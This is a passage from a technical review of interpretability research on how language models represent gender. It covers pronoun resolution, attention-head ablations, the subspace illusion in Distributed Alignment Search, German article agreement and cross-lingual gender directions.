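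The comparison of weights slightly disadvantages binding, however, because binding gets a single weight, while recency and stereotype each get a separate weight for "he", "she" and "they". These extra weights can capture a general preference for one pronoun. In Qwen, where the stereotype is always "he", the stereotype weight is a constant bonus for "he". Adding such a constant to every version of the sum would show how much recency and stereotype contribute beyond it.

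The similarity scores are also less impressive than they look. The paper describes them as the percentage of model behaviour explained, but a similarity of 0.98 doesn't mean that the sum predicts 98 per cent of answers. Suppose a model gives "he", "she" and "they" probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the sum predicts 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. The similarity is about 0.98, even though the most likely pronoun is "he" for the model and "she" for the sum.

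These scores also don't test the subspaces that DAS found. Trinley and colleagues collected the probabilities by copying the whole activation from the source into the base, without a learned rotation. The sum therefore describes how models respond when all the information at one place changes together. It could fit well even if the learned subspaces had no role in ordinary runs.

### Removing the heads that copy pronouns

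Ablating attention heads also doesn't require learning a subspace. Earlier research found that some heads copy exact tokens, while others copy whole words as concepts. Trinley and colleagues expected binding and stereotype to depend on concept copying, and recency to depend on token copying.

To find the two kinds of head, the researchers used pairs of texts with the same sentences in a different order, so that the technician came first in one text and the customer came first in the other. They copied one head's output at a time from one text to the other and ranked the heads by how much the copying raised the probability of a chosen pronoun. They then set the top heads to zero on 50 new texts. The table shows accuracy before and after.

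| Model | Concept heads removed | Accuracy | Token heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00, then 0.96 | 21 | 0.48, then 0.76 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94, then 0.16 | 72 | 0.80, then 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80, then 0.16 | 41 | 0.34, then 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98, then 0.70 | 61 | 0.68, then 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98, then 0.86 | 49 | 0.80, then 0.64 |
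| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88, then 0.30 | 1 | 0.46, then 0.90 |

Two of the changes printed in the paper don't match these accuracies. For the token heads, the paper gives +0.40 for Llama and −0.36 for OLMo-2-7B, but the accuracies imply +0.28 and −0.26.

Removing a few concept heads severely reduced accuracy in three of the models, while removing the same number of random heads lowered it by at most 0.07. Llama's drop was small and no larger than the drop from removing random heads. Trinley and colleagues conclude that most models copy concepts through a few important heads and spread token copying over many weaker ones.

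Removing 21 token heads made Llama more accurate, and removing a single head from Qwen nearly doubled its accuracy. In both cases, the rest of the model must have had enough information to produce the right pronoun, and the removed heads had been pushing the output towards a different one. Trinley and colleagues describe the change as a switch from recency bias to the correct answer.

The printed example doesn't fit that description. Its text for the token heads mentions the customer first and the technician second, so the latest pronoun is the technician's, and a model that repeated it would be right.

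The ranking method may have selected a different kind of head. The table compares three idealised heads, assuming the technician is "he" and the customer is "she". The last column shows how the probability of "he" changes when the head's output from the technician-first text replaces its output in the customer-first text.

| The head copies | Technician first | Customer first | Probability of "he" after the patch |
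|---|---|---|---|
| The technician's pronoun | he | he | Unchanged |
| The latest pronoun | she | he | Falls |
| The first pronoun | he | she | Rises |

The search for concept heads used this patch and selected for the largest rises, so it would favour heads that copy the first pronoun over heads that follow the technician. The search for token heads patched in the opposite direction and measured the probability of "she", which again rises only for heads that copy the first pronoun.

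Real heads don't fall neatly into these types, and the printed examples may not match the procedure exactly. But a head that copied the first pronoun would explain why Qwen improved without that head, since the first pronoun in those texts was the customer's. The increases are still good evidence that signals compete inside the model, but weaker evidence that recency had been the dominant one.

### Whether a learned subspace can mislead

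A DAS search can find a subspace that changes the output even though the model doesn't normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen when the search combines two unrelated directions. One direction differs between the texts but has no effect on the output. The paper calls the other direction dormant because it could affect the output but normally has the same value in both texts.

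Suppose an activation has coordinates (a, b) and contributes 2b to the logit difference, "she" minus "he". It is (1, 0) when the technician is "she" and (−1, 0) when the technician is "he". The coordinate a encodes the technician's pronoun, but nothing reads it, and b is always 0. Now take the "she" text as the source and the "he" text as the base:

| What the swap copies from the source | Base activation after the swap | Change in logit difference |
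|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Only the part along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | +2 |
| Only the part along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −2 |

The diagonal swap makes "she" more likely by setting b to a value it never has in either text. A search for swaps that make "she" more likely would find this diagonal and appear to have found where the model represents the technician's pronoun, even though this part of the model normally doesn't affect the choice.

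Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2's indirect object task, where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. They used DAS to find a direction in one MLP that seemed to encode the position of a name, even though earlier research had found that this MLP contributes very little. Swapping the activation along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, while swapping the MLP's whole activation had little effect.

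Wu and others disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. They argue that such effects can still be meaningful, according to the summary in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026). The disagreement is partly about the difference between control and use. The diagonal in the toy example can control the pronoun, but it doesn't explain how the model normally chooses one.

Trinley and colleagues swapped subspaces of the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion than the inside of an MLP. An MLP's output matrix ignores many directions in its hidden activations, so a search there has many ignored directions to combine with dormant ones. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream and confirmed with further experiments that it was faithful to the model's computation.

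However, Tanyel and Ayvaz found inflated effects in the residual stream too. In six small models, they compared one-dimensional DAS with copying the whole activation at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although copying the whole activation had no significant effect in the expected direction, even in the most favourable context they tried. These effects were mostly small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of changing the entire input.

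Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, like +2 and −2 in the table. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Cross-entropy, the usual objective for DAS, keeps rewarding a larger effect and so favours such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of copying the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared.

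Trinley and colleagues also trained with cross-entropy, so their accuracies may partly reflect the search for a subspace. For binding, copying the whole activation at the same layer and token would be a fair comparison if the base and source differ only in the technician's pronoun. If copying the learned subspace produced "she" much more often than copying the whole activation, the excess would not be evidence that the model normally uses binding. The comparison would be less useful for stereotypes, because the target can differ from the source's own answer, so copying the whole activation would often fail.

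An untrained model would provide another control. It can't have learned to connect a technician with a pronoun, so any success DAS had on the binding pairs would have to come from the search. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote an earlier benchmark, CausalGym, as reporting that DAS finds effects even in newly initialised models.

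## Languages whose nouns have grammatical gender

German nouns have grammatical gender. For example, "die Gabel" (the fork) is feminine and "der Boden" (the floor) is masculine. The Spanish word for fork, "el tenedor", is masculine, as a pair of translated sentences in *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020) shows.

A noun's gender can also differ from the gender of the person it refers to. "Das Mädchen" (the girl) is neuter, like every German diminutive in "-chen". A German writer can then refer to her as "es" (it), to agree with the noun, or "sie" (she), to agree with the girl. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) illustrates the mismatch with Mark Twain's literal translation from German, in which a fishwife has a fish scale in its eye "and it cannot get her out".

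### Six articles for twelve cells

German articles also change with case, which marks a noun's role in the sentence. The nominative is for the subject, the accusative for the direct object, the dative for the indirect object and after some prepositions, and the genitive for possession. Four cases and three genders make twelve cells, but the singular has only six definite articles:

| Case | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
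|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | der | das | die |
| Accusative | den | das | die |
| Dative | dem | dem | der |
| Genitive | des | des | der |

"Der" goes with a masculine subject, but it is also the feminine article in the dative and genitive.

People who learn German have to memorise that "Gabel" (fork) is feminine, but they can then work out "mit der Gabel" (with the fork), because "mit" takes the dative and feminine singular nouns take "der" in the dative. A language model might work the same way, or it might store the article for each noun in each case. For 10,000 nouns, the first method requires storing 10,000 genders and one table of articles, while the second requires storing articles for up to 40,000 combinations of noun and case.

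Correct output doesn't show whether a model uses a rule or a large memory. *GRUFF* (2026), a German counterpart to the English tests of pronoun fidelity, found that models nearly always chose a traditional pronoun that agreed with the noun, even when no earlier sentence had used one. For nouns with gender-neutral forms, they almost never chose the newer pronouns "xier" and "en" unless the text had already introduced them. Either a rule or a large memory could produce the first result, and the second is also consistent with both, since a model can't apply a pattern it has hardly seen.

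In *Tabula nearly rasa* (2019), a network that processed German one character at a time could match an article to its noun even with an adjective between them, while a comparison model fell to chance. Memorising neighbouring words therefore can't fully explain the network's success, but memorising looser combinations might. *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (2024) provides a better test by using invented nouns whose gender a model can learn only from a few examples. A model that represents gender abstractly should apply it to agreeing words that weren't in those examples, where memorised combinations would not help.

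### Changing one article and measuring the others

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, looked for the rule inside six models, from German versions of BERT with just over 100 million parameters to a Llama model with 3.2 billion. They hid an article in a Wikipedia sentence and calculated how the model's weights would have to change for it to prefer a different one. Their method, GRADIEND, has four steps:

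1. Compute the gradient of the model's error for the right article and for a chosen wrong one, such as "die" in place of "der". A gradient states, for every weight, how quickly the error changes with that weight.
2. Subtract one gradient from the other, which gives a difference D.
3. Train a small network to compress the wrong article's gradient g into a single number h, and to reconstruct D from h.
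4. Add a multiple of the reconstructed D to the model's weights and measure the articles' probabilities in all twelve cells.

The small network computes

h = tanh(e · g + b) and D ≈ h · d + c

where e, b, d and c are learned. For an edit between "der" and "die", h should be near 1 in one direction and near −1 in the other. The researchers also included sentences from the other cells, but with the right article in both roles, so that D was zero and h should be near 0. They kept only edits that preserved at least 99 per cent of the model's language-modelling score on neutral text.

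An edit might change "der" to "die" in the nominative, as if a masculine subject were feminine. If it changes an abstract representation of gender, masculine nouns should become more feminine in the other cases too, so "der" should replace "dem" in the dative and "des" in the genitive. If it affects only the pair of words, "die" should become more likely relative to "der" wherever "der" occurs, including the feminine dative, where "der" is already the feminine form. Drechsel and colleagues call this second pattern spillover.

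They found some of each. The reverse edit, from "die" to "der", made "des" more likely in the masculine genitive, as the rule predicts, but also in the neuter genitive, which shares the article but not the gender. The table shows the average change in the probability of "die", in percentage points, after three edits to GermanBERT, all from "der" to "die". Bold marks the cell each edit targeted. "Der" is the correct article in all three cells.

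| Intended change | Masculine nominative | Feminine genitive | Feminine dative | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine to feminine, in the nominative | **0.04** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Dative to accusative, for feminine nouns | 0.05 | 0.04 | **0.33** | 0.09 |
| Genitive to accusative, for feminine nouns | 0.66 | **1.85** | 1.40 | 0.18 |

The last edit should affect only the case of feminine nouns, but it also raised "die" for masculine subjects, by more than a third as much as in the cell it targeted. The two cells differ in both gender and case, but both use the word "der".

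Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models are unlikely to rely purely on rules and that they depend at least partly on memorised associations. However, the changes are very small, and most would not change the model's preferred article. The first two edits also raised the probability of "die" more on neutral text than in the article sentences outside their own cell, but the changes on neutral text varied so much that their averages were not statistically significant.

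### Spillover in a model that follows the rule

A model with no memorised pairs could show the same spillover. Suppose that it determines gender and case perfectly, then sets r to 1 in cells that need "die" and to −1 in cells that need "der". It chooses between the two articles by computing

score("die") − score("der") = w · r + k

with w = 4 and k = 0. For a masculine subject, r is −1 and the difference is −4. A small gradient step towards "die" changes w to 3.9 and k to 0.1, which raises the difference to −3.8. But r is also −1 in the feminine dative, so the difference there rises to −3.8 too. The edit spills over completely because the model uses the same last step whenever it writes "der".

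GRADIEND's training doesn't prevent this. It uses sentences from other cells to train the small network to give their gradients an h of 0, but it doesn't test how the finished edit affects those sentences.

The same problem affects a comparison of weights. For each edit, Drechsel and colleagues listed the 1,000 weights that it changes most. Among edits between "der" and "die", the most similar pair shared an average of 84 per cent of these weights across the six models, compared with 39 per cent in a control group of edits whose cells have four different articles. Memorization would explain this gap, but so would a common last step for writing "der" and "die", similar to the late neurons that "sister" and "nurse" share and that help to write pronouns.

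The control group covers feminine and neuter nouns in the accusative and dative, so it includes two edits that change the gender from feminine to neuter, "die" to "das" and "der" to "dem". If GermanBERT changed gender through one set of weights, these two edits should overlap heavily. No pair in the control group overlapped by more than 27 per cent, which is far above chance in a model with over 100 million weights but well below the 73 per cent for the most similar edits between "der" and "die". In GermanBERT, the weights involved in an edit therefore seem to depend more on the particular articles than on the change of gender.

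The study doesn't test whether the model memorises articles for particular nouns. The researchers could test this by learning an edit from sentences with half of the nouns and applying it to the other half. They see a hint that larger models memorise less, because Llama was the only model in which "der" didn't show the expected spillover in the feminine dative and genitive. But Llama is hard to compare with the BERT models. It reads from left to right and reaches the article before the noun, so the researchers had to add a separate article classifier that could use both sides of the gap. A program labelled the gender and case of each article, and a hand check found 82 per cent of its labels correct.

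### A direction for "she" that works in other languages

Two German articles can share a form, but English "she" and Bulgarian "тя" share no letters. If an intervention learned from English also changes the Bulgarian pronoun, the effect is therefore less likely to come from memorization of particular words.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tried this in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. The gender prompts covered 13 languages and were sentences like "Mary lied because", where the expected next word is "she", and "James lied because", where it is "he". The Italian version of the first was "Maria rise perché", followed by "lei". At each layer and position, the researchers used Distributed Alignment Search to find one direction in one language along which swapping the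 model's activations between the two prompts also swapped the predicted pronouns. They then applied that direction, unchanged, to the other languages. Their score rises when the swap makes the other person's pronoun more likely and the original one less likely.

The directions worked best in the language they came from, but in every model their effect in other languages was significantly larger than in either control. One control kept the names and replaced the pronouns with unrelated words, so the measured choice was between "dog" and "give". A direction that merely disturbed the output might have shifted this choice too. The other control applied the directions to different constructions, such as the choice between "is" and "are".

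The position where the swap worked also changed with depth, from the name in early layers to the verb in middle layers and "because" in late layers. GPT-2's circuit for tag questions also passes gender through a word between the name and the pronoun. These results make it more likely that models pass gender through an intermediate word in other sentences, including some where that word isn't "is".

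The random-label control doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Every model has a direction at its last layer that makes "she" more likely and "he" less likely, and this direction would have little effect on "dog" and "give". If a multilingual model stores "she" and "lei" along similar output directions, the English swap could carry over to Italian as a translation of the pronoun. For their other two constructions, Boguraev and colleagues checked for this by measuring different words of the same grammatical kind, such as "has" and "have" in place of "is" and "are". They couldn't do this for gender because they found no other pair of pronouns that works in every language.

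They also cite weaker transfer between languages with less similar syntax as evidence against the translation explanation. This pattern held for gender at all three positions. But they report that languages with similar syntax also tend to share vocabulary pieces and related words, which could make translations line up better, so the pattern fits both explanations. Transfer at the name in early layers is stronger evidence for a shared representation of gender, since the model is still far from writing a pronoun there.

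The amount of training data may also matter more for gender than the paper's general conclusion suggests. In mGPT, the only one of the four models with open training data, languages that gave and received more transfer on the gender prompts tended to have more training documents. The correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.23 and 0.20 for the other two constructions. All three figures are rough because they are based on so few languages.

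These prompts mostly test the gender of people, not of nouns. Chinese, Japanese and Korean have no grammatical gender, and their prompts mark the person's gender with a title or suffix, such as the Chinese for "Mr" and "Mrs". In Russian, however, past-tense verbs agree with the subject in gender. "Walked" is "ходил" for a man and "ходила" for a woman, so a direction found at the verb could represent grammatical agreement as well as the gender of the name.

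### Shared features and shared neurons

The idea that languages share a representation of gender inside a model predates these interventions. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, studied three multilingual encoders and 43 languages. For each language, they used a probe to choose the 50 coordinates of a word's vector that best predicted its gender, then counted how many of the 50 each pair of languages shared. They tested the probe on words outside its training data.

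Only some pairs of languages shared more gender neurons than expected by chance. Of 378 pairs, the overlap was statistically significant for 15 per cent in multilingual BERT, 32 per cent in the base version of another encoder, XLM-R, and 19 per cent in its large version. For neurons that encode number (singular or plural), the figures were 40, 51 and 74 per cent.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found gender information that was much more widely shared. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

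x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · vᵢ + ε

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its strength, which is zero for most features, and ε is what the features don't capture. They trained one autoencoder for the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and one for Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. They then trained probes for gender, number and other categories in each language and listed the 32 features that affected each probe most. Feature 22860 was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that had grammatical gender.

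When the researchers removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the probes' average performance in Llama fell to 61 per cent. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64 per cent. These results show that the probes depend on shared features, but not how the model chooses articles.

The researchers therefore also changed features while the models translated. For each category, they set one feature to a multiple of its highest observed value and checked whether the translation changed, for example from a feminine to a masculine pronoun. The intended change often occurred, and the other categories they tested rarely changed. Sometimes the output was nonsense, and some features with large effects on a probe had little effect on the translation. Because the values lay outside the normal range, the successes are stronger evidence that these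 features can control the translation than that the models normally use them to translate.

Two differences between the studies could explain why one found more sharing. A feature can combine many neurons, so two languages could share a feature even if their 50 best neurons differ. Stańczak and colleagues also probed single words in the last layer, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues summed activations over whole sentences in a middle layer.

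The kind of gender may also matter, because languages may share the gender of people more than the gender of nouns, though neither study tested this. A single-word probe has to classify many inanimate nouns, like "Gabel" and "tenedor" (both "fork"), whose genders differ between languages. A probe on a sum over a sentence uses a mix of the genders of several nouns and information about the people in it, so a feature for men or women could help it in every language. The steering examples were also about people, such as "Hannah lachte, weil" (Hannah laughed because), which leads to "sie", and "Lukas lachte, weil", which leads to "er".

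That would also reduce the conflict with the German articles. A model needs only gender to choose "sie" after "Hannah", and English makes the same distinction. To choose "der" before "Gabel", it needs the gender of that particular German noun, its case, and a table of articles that other languages don't have. A model could therefore have an abstract gender for people and still treat articles partly as separate patterns.

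### Units that respond to several kinds of agreement

A model might also use the same components to check every kind of agreement between words. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared seven models' activations on grammatical and ungrammatical versions of sentences. For each of 67 English constructions, they selected the 1 per cent of residual-stream coordinates, or units, whose activation differed most between the versions. Setting these units to zero lowered the models' accuracy by 7.6 per cent on average, compared with 1.7 per cent for random units.

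Units for subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement ("this book", "these books") and agreement of words like "herself" overlapped with one another by 15 to 23 per cent, but with units for constructions other than agreement by only 6 to 8 per cent.

Only some of these tests involve gender:

| Language | Tests that involve gender | Other agreement tests |
|---|---|---|
| English | Words like "herself" and the person they refer to | The same words in number; subjects and verbs; determiners and nouns |
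| Russian | Subjects and past-tense verbs; adjectives and nouns; pronouns and the nouns they refer to | The same relations in number, person or case |
| Chinese | Written "he" and "she" | Pronouns in number; classifiers and nouns |
| 57 languages together | None | Subjects and verbs, in number |

The Russian tests come closest to testing grammatical gender because a Russian adjective has to agree with its noun even when the noun names an object, such as a table. But the researchers report averages over categories that mix gender with number, person and case, so the results don't isolate gender. The finding that similar languages share more units comes from the analysis of 57 languages, which covers only number. In the one model the researchers used for Russian and Chinese, agreement units overlapped with the English ones by 10 per cent for Russian and 2 per cent for Chinese, compared with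 1 per cent expected by chance.

Units shared between kinds of agreement also do not necessarily encode gender. A unit that responds whenever two words fail to match could help detect the errors in "herself" after "John" and "are" after "the man" without distinguishing masculine from feminine. Some units may respond to a wider range of errors. Kryvosheieva and colleagues identified units using sentences in which they had replaced a noun or verb with one that was grammatical but out of place. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent, close to the lowest overlap between kinds of agreement.

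### The noun's gender and the person's gender

None of these experiments separates the grammatical gender of a noun from the gender of the person it refers to. Drechsel and colleagues combined "der Mann" (the man) and "der Boden" (the floor) in the same cell. Boguraev and colleagues used names, for which the two genders coincide. The labels Brinkmann and colleagues used for their probes don't distinguish masculine nouns for people from masculine nouns for things.

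Two other studies each provide part of what such an experiment would need. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) estimates how changing a Spanish noun's gender affects its representation, but only for nouns that refer to people, such as "programador" and "programadora" (a male and a female programmer). It leaves out inanimate nouns because they have no version in the other gender to compare. For example, "puente" (bridge) is always masculine. But changing "programador" to "programadora" changes the person's gender as well as the noun's. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) avoids this problem by using inanimate nouns, and finds gender directions in Romance languages by taking the difference between group averages. It leaves interventions and comparisons between layers to future work.

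There is some reason to expect a model's representations of grammatical gender and of people's gender to overlap. According to *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (2023), the meanings shared within a gender class often come from its animate nouns. In German text, "die" and "sie" occur with most words for women and also with "Gabel" (fork), so a model trained on German could place forks and women on the same side of one axis.

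The German noun "das Mädchen" (the girl) is grammatically neuter but refers to a female person, so it could show whether a model represents grammatical gender separately from a person's gender. A researcher would find one direction from inanimate nouns, such as "die Gabel" (the fork) and "das Messer" (the knife), and another from names, such as Hannah and Lukas. The test text would continue "das Mädchen, das" (the girl who), where the second "das" has to agree with the noun, and later refer to the girl as "sie" (she). If the two genders are represented separately, moving "Mädchen" towards "Gabel" along the first direction should change the second "das" to "die" without affecting "sie". Moving it towards "Lukas" along the second direction should change "sie" to "er" (he) without affecting "das". If either direction changed both words, the model would be using at least some of the same information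 for the noun and the girl.
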